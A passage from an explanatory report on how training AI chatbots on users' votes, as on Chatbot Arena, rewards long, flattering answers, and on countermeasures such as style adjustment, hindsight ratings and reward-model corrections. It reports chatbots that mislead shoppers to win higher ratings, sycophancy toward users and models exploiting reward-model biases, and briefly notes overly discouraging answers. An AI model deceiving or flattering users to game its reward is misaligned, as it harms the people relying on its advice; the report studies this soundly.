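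To measure the effect of such data, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, with different shares of Arena data. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, the AI-judged test Shi and colleagues had also used, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard, against a Llama model | MMLU score |
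|---|---|---|
| none | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, the figure given in the paper's abstract, but general knowledge didn't improve. The researchers see this as a sign that a company can fit a model to Arena without making it better overall. The model may instead have learned from the data to write better answers, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure.

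LMArena pointed out that no human voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the site. In October 2026, the company itself provided more direct evidence that training with Arena's votes can raise a model's place in Arena's ranking. It reported that it had trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev using 5 million of its votes, and that the model rose to second place in the live ranking for images. The training also rewarded images for meeting explicit criteria, so the votes may not account for the whole rise.

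### The Maverick that Meta didn't release

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Its announcement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, advertised a rating of 1417 points, which placed second according to the published version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", a different model from the one people could download.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving that model, and The Decoder (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

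Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. It could have done so by training on people's preferences, by choosing among the versions it tested, or both. The drop of thirty places suggests that such tuning can raise a model's ranking considerably, although the two versions may have differed in other ways. Because Meta released the other version, voters' tastes affected Meta's advertising more than the model people received.

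heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. They are stricter now. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants a rating on the leaderboard shortly before a model's public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model turns out to be different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it has tested the new one.

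### Adjusting for style

Arena can reduce the advantage of long, heavily formatted answers after people have voted. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added differences in style to the rating formula. For length alone, it becomes

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

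The number γ measures how much voters favor length, and Arena estimates it and the models' strengths together from the votes. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

Suppose a model wins 55% of its comparisons with another model, and its answers are always twice as long. The fraction in the formula is then 1/3. If γ is 0.6, length adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning. A 55% win rate corresponds to log-odds of about 0.2, so the two models' adjusted ratings would be about equal.

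When Li and colleagues applied the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Length mattered much more than any kind of formatting.

Arena later added emojis and tone to the factors its ranking adjusts for. Very cheerful answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. After the change, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

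The adjustment can also remove too much. Some answers are longer because they include a step the user needed, and the formula can't distinguish that step from padding. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest randomized experiments to solve it. In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its ranking of search models for style by default because style affected votes on search differently from votes on other tasks. The default ranking therefore did not correct for extra citations, which voters reward even when the citations are irrelevant.

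A bigger limitation is that the formula corrects only for measured features, which don't include flattery or confident mistakes. The tone measure helps only a little, because Arena tells the AI model that labels the tone to ignore what the user wrote. An answer that calmly agrees with a user's false belief or calmly invents a fact will count as neutral. If companies compete for the adjusted rating, they have less reason to make answers longer but just as much reason to make them agreeable.

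The adjustment also leaves the votes unchanged. A company that trains a reward model on the raw votes will still get a model that gives long answers higher scores, unless the company makes a similar correction.

### Arena's rules and methods in 2026

Arena still lets companies test several versions of an unreleased model and withdraw any of them. Its policy sets no maximum number of versions beyond what its system can handle. Since September 2025, it has marked an anonymously tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. These later votes correct for scores that were high by chance, but a company can still choose the version that voters like best.

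Arena also removes personal data from conversations and shares them with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models. According to its *FAQ*, Arena earns money by selling evaluations to customers including AI companies. Those companies have an interest in their ranking, but outsiders can check part of Arena's work because it publishes its ranking code and some of its data.

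Some votes now come from people who did not visit the site to compare models. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons, much as ChatGPT's two-answer screen interrupts a conversation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that people in these chats favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to. Arena corrects for both biases in its formula. The second bias could also affect the results when a company tests another developer's model against its own inside its product.

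In July 2026, Arena acknowledged that votes may not reflect factual accuracy, because checking claims by hand is slow. It introduced a ranking that combines votes with an accuracy score, but users have to switch it on, so the standard ranking still depends on votes. An answer that flatters the user can also do well on both measures if all its factual claims are true.

Later that month, Arena began ranking models with reward models based on millions of its votes, as Arena's *Product Changelog* records. A company that could use such a system freely could compare hundreds of versions instead of 27, without waiting for voters. The results would depend less on luck in the voting and more on the reward model's mistakes. Such mistakes mattered more when Gao and colleagues let a reward model choose from more and more answers.

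## Which countermeasures work, and against what?

The most promising measure is to ask users to judge an answer again once they know how it turned out, though the evidence for this comes from a simulated shop. Other measures can reduce noise in users' choices or stop a reward model from exaggerating what people like. These measures do little about mistakes that people can't see, and some replace one fault with another.

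### Collecting better choices

Besides letting users call a tie or skip the question, a company can add a "both bad" button for pairs in which even the better answer isn't good enough. In the earlier example of a model that is right 20% of the time, both answers are wrong in 64 out of 100 pairs. If users notice this in half of those pairs and press the button, the data will contain 32 fewer wins for wrong answers. The 32 that remain tend to involve more convincing mistakes.

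Random order corrects for position but doesn't make anyone read both answers.

Asking users again later can catch mistakes they couldn't see at first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS*, using a simulated shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. They argue that people who rate a chatbot right after a conversation are partly guessing how its advice will turn out, and that the chatbot can influence their guess.

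Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to a customer and an unsuitable one is worth −1, and a particular television has a 10% chance of being suitable. If the chatbot convinces the customer that the chance is 90%, the purchase appears to have an expected value of 0.8, but its true expected value is −0.8. Customers who rate the chatbot immediately reward the false claim, while those who rate it after delivery usually punish it.

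Waiting for real outcomes takes time and could expose people to harm, so the researchers simulated them. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played customers who couldn't see the chatbot's table of product features. It judged which of two conversations had served the customer better, either immediately or after being told whether the purchase met the customer's needs. The researchers trained smaller chatbots on 10,000 comparisons of each kind.

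They also scored the customers' decisions. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when the cheapest cost $400 scored 0.8.

Training on immediate judgments made simulated customers more satisfied but made their decisions worse, until the average decision score was negative. Training on hindsight judgments improved both satisfaction and decisions. Then 200 real people shopped with one chatbot or the other.

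| Result for real shoppers | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | Chatbot trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users rated the two chatbots almost the same right after the chat, although one led to much worse decisions. If ratings follow a bell curve and we compare a random user of each chatbot, the user of the worse one would have given the higher rating about 51% of the time right after the chat, and about 29% of the time once both users knew the outcome.

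The shop was an easy case for hindsight because the researchers told participants what to look for, such as 8K resolution, and a table showed whether they had got it. There is no such table for someone deciding whether to leave a partner. A chatbot can't improve its score by misleading the user if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what it says, but bad advice will still score well if the simulator is wrong about the world.

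A company could instead ask real users later whether a recipe worked or a repair held, but the people who reply may differ from those who don't, and good advice sometimes fails through bad luck. The effect of training on hindsight judgments may also be limited to the kind of task used in training. On a separate test, the model's sycophancy rate was 68.5% before training, 66.7% after training on hindsight judgments and 70.0% after training on immediate ones.

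### Helping people check answers

AI can also help people find errors before they choose. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that criticized other models' output. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had raters and an AI fact-checker judge 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several raters was right 71.3% of the time.

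The researchers then gave raters different kinds of help with those 280 sentences. Individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Seeing the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected raised this to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict was not clearly better than no help, because raters did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The best system was right 91.3% of the time. It used the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence was high, and otherwise used the majority verdict of raters who had seen the quotations.

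By a later round, when raters had more experience, the quotations no longer helped them with the difficult sentences. Individual raters without help were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5 mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but did not clearly improve on questions it got wrong.

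In October 2026, a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found that AI help can make people worse at catching AI errors. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model. For others, a Gemini model split the task into steps and filled in the ones it was confident about. The table gives the accuracy of the most common verdict among three raters.

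| Help from AI | Accuracy on all questions, without and with help | Accuracy where the AI was wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| candidate answers | 62.5%, 61.7% | 36.7%, 20.6% |
| task split into steps | 62.5%, 64.5% | 36.2%, 21.8% |

Overall accuracy rose with the steps, even though people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. A reward model trained on such judgments would learn more of the AI's mistakes.

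The raters who saw candidate answers were in much the same position as a user choosing between AI replies. When the answer the AI ranked first was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test about detecting deception and 16% on a test about values. Picking at random would have found it at least a third of the time. The candidates appeared in random order, so the raters weren't just following the AI's ranking.

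The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the decline. Unlike the models used for comparison, the assistants also couldn't search the web on some factual tasks. Still, the pattern fits the earlier studies, in which showing people the AI's verdict helped mostly when the verdict was right.

Some forms of help work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examines default judgments, which are court rulings against people who didn't respond to a lawsuit. It reports that people reviewing them with AI generally did better than either people or the AI alone, and caught most of the AI's mistakes. One likely reason is that reviewers could check each legal requirement separately. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies on subjects that participants were unlikely to know well, and neither found an overall advantage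 from the forms of help it tested.

When a screen shows two chatbot replies, these results favor adding quotations from sources without saying which reply is right. None of these studies tested this on users doing their own work.

### Correcting the reward model

If people overvalue length, a company can subtract points for it:

corrected score = score − λ × length / 100

Length is in tokens, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Arena's style adjustment does something similar to the ratings of whole models.

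The penalty can also make a model more confident and less accurate. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with λ at 0, 4 and 8. At the highest setting, its average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. One likely reason for the added confidence is that caveats add length, so a model penalized for length will drop them.

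Lamparth and colleagues proved that testing a corrected reward model only on a fixed collection of answers cannot show whether a bias has gone or moved elsewhere, even if the company knows the true quality of every answer. The new fault shows up only in the answers that the corrected reward model goes on to favor. The researchers recommend using the reward model to train a model or to pick the best of N answers, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together in the results. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias.

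They also retested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all answers to a set of general requests, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same request, however, four of the five models favored shorter answers after the correction. Best-of-N only compares answers to the same request, so the overall figure made the correction look better than it was.

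Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, vaguer, more sycophantic, more jargon-heavy or more like a list, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then trained reward models on additional pairs in which the exaggerated version was labeled the worse answer. After this training, the reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often the reward models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. For sycophancy, though, disagreement with people rose slightly.

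This method aims for a reward model that agrees with people, so it can't remove a bias that people share. Replacing people with AI judges may not remove it either. In the same study, people preferred the sycophantic version about half the time, while AI judges from early 2025 preferred it 75% to 85% of the time.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests whether a reward model scores a correct answer above a flattering but wrong one. Its corrected reward model did so more reliably than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The test needs known correct answers, so it leaves out most personal advice.

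A company can also combine users' reactions with separate rewards for accuracy and safety, as OpenAI did with thumbs ratings and Han and colleagues did with hearts. But if the company adds the rewards together, a charming enough answer can still score well despite an error. The company could instead reject answers that fail an accuracy check and use users' reactions only to choose among the rest, so that charm can't make up for any error the check catches.

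### Selecting less aggressively

The company can also reduce the damage from training by limiting how far it follows the reward model, for example by mixing in reference data or using the KL penalty. The KL penalty still allows very large changes in the probability of rare answers, because the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies an answer's probability by exp(score/β).

Suppose nearly all answers score 0, β is 0.1, and one answer in a million wrongly scores 1. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, the ideal trained model gives the overrated answer about 2% of the time. Huang and colleagues use a more cautious rule that replaces the exponential with a straight line:

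new probability = old probability × max(0, (score − λ) / β)

Here λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 100%. In the example it is −0.1, so the overrated answer becomes only 11 times as likely, or about one in 90,000. (The two formulas use β slightly differently, but a straight line grows far more slowly than an exponential in any case.)

The method applies this rule without retraining the model. It estimates λ from a batch of answers, then goes through candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to the factor in the formula. The user gets the first accepted answer. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that one is accepted, but doesn't keep pushing the choice toward the highest-scoring answers. Huang and colleagues proved that, as a result, quality never falls below a guaranteed level, however many candidates the system generates.

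The cautious method looks most useful when the reward model is poor. The researchers tested it with the small model Phi-3 Mini on school math problems, using 8,192 candidates. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to ordinary answers, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained slightly more, 13.1% compared with 12.4%. The comparison favored the cautious method, because the researchers used its best β but did not tune the number of candidates for best-of-N.

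Khalaf and colleagues studied a softer version of best-of-N that chooses among the candidates by the Luce rule, so it sometimes passes over the highest-scoring one. A single number sets how strongly it favors high scores. The best setting is the point where higher scores no longer go with higher quality among the answers it chooses.

In one experiment, where the reward model misjudged only the top-scoring 5% of answers, the softer method produced answers about 10% higher in quality than ordinary best-of-N when there were about 50 or more candidates. However, finding the right setting for the method requires a sample of reliable quality ratings. A company that used users' picks as those ratings would find the setting that users like best, which is not necessarily the one that produces the best answers.

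All these methods protect against the reward model's errors. If the reward model correctly predicts that users will like a confident but wrong answer, a more cautious choice only makes such answers less common.

### Testing before release

OpenAI's promise to let personality problems block a release helps only if the company can measure those problems and decides what level is unacceptable.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) indicates how much sycophancy remains in Claude's answers. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An AI classifier judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure and gave only as much praise as an idea deserved. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about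 relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Relationship conversations made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back against its advice (18%) as when they didn't (9%), and users pushed back most often on relationships. Claude also had only the user's side of the story, and in some conversations it agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong.

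Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways people push back. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well each answer followed Anthropic's written principles. This resembles asking a user to choose between two answers, except that a model with instructions judges them.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. That figure comes from a deliberately difficult test in which the model had to continue real conversations that had already become sycophantic, so the 25% rate in ordinary conversations may not have halved. Anthropic had changed other things too and doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement.

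Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the model's test results, says it is "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6. The card also expresses a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that a model can become too discouraging. A release test that measures only flattery would give such a model a good score.

Small increases are also hard to detect. If a company tests 1,000 conversations with each model, a rise in sycophancy from 9% to 12% would be barely distinguishable from chance. A model that flatters only a few susceptible users could easily pass such a test, as the simulated therapy chatbot passed standard tests.

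### Is it paternalistic to overrule users?

If users pick warm, agreeable answers, a company that trains its model to be less agreeable may be replacing their taste with its own. Anthropic's training for Opus 4.7 is open to this objection, because a model applied principles the company had written and no user chose between the answers.

The objection is convincing for tone, length and layout, since users can hardly be wrong about which tone they enjoy. A company could let each person choose a warmer or more reserved style. The objection is less convincing when people change their own judgment after learning more. Shoppers in the hindsight study rated one chatbot 3.74 right after the chat and 2.65 after learning what they had bought. A company that trains on the later rating respects their judgment at least as much as one that trains on the earlier rating.

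Something similar seems to happen in real conversations. Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that, in rare cases, they undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, yet those people initially rated those conversations positively (The Decoder, *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*).

Not every correction for sycophancy is justified. Someone who wanted comfort after an argument may still be glad they got it a month later, even if a classifier labels the conversation sycophantic. If a company believes users would prefer franker advice once they have had time to reflect, it should ask them then. Anthropic proposes follow-up interviews for a related purpose, to learn what people did after receiving guidance.

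When a model is trained on users' picks, one person's pick affects the answers other people get, and repeated training on picks between two answers can eliminate what a minority prefers. A personal setting for tone avoids this because it changes only the answers of the person who chose it.
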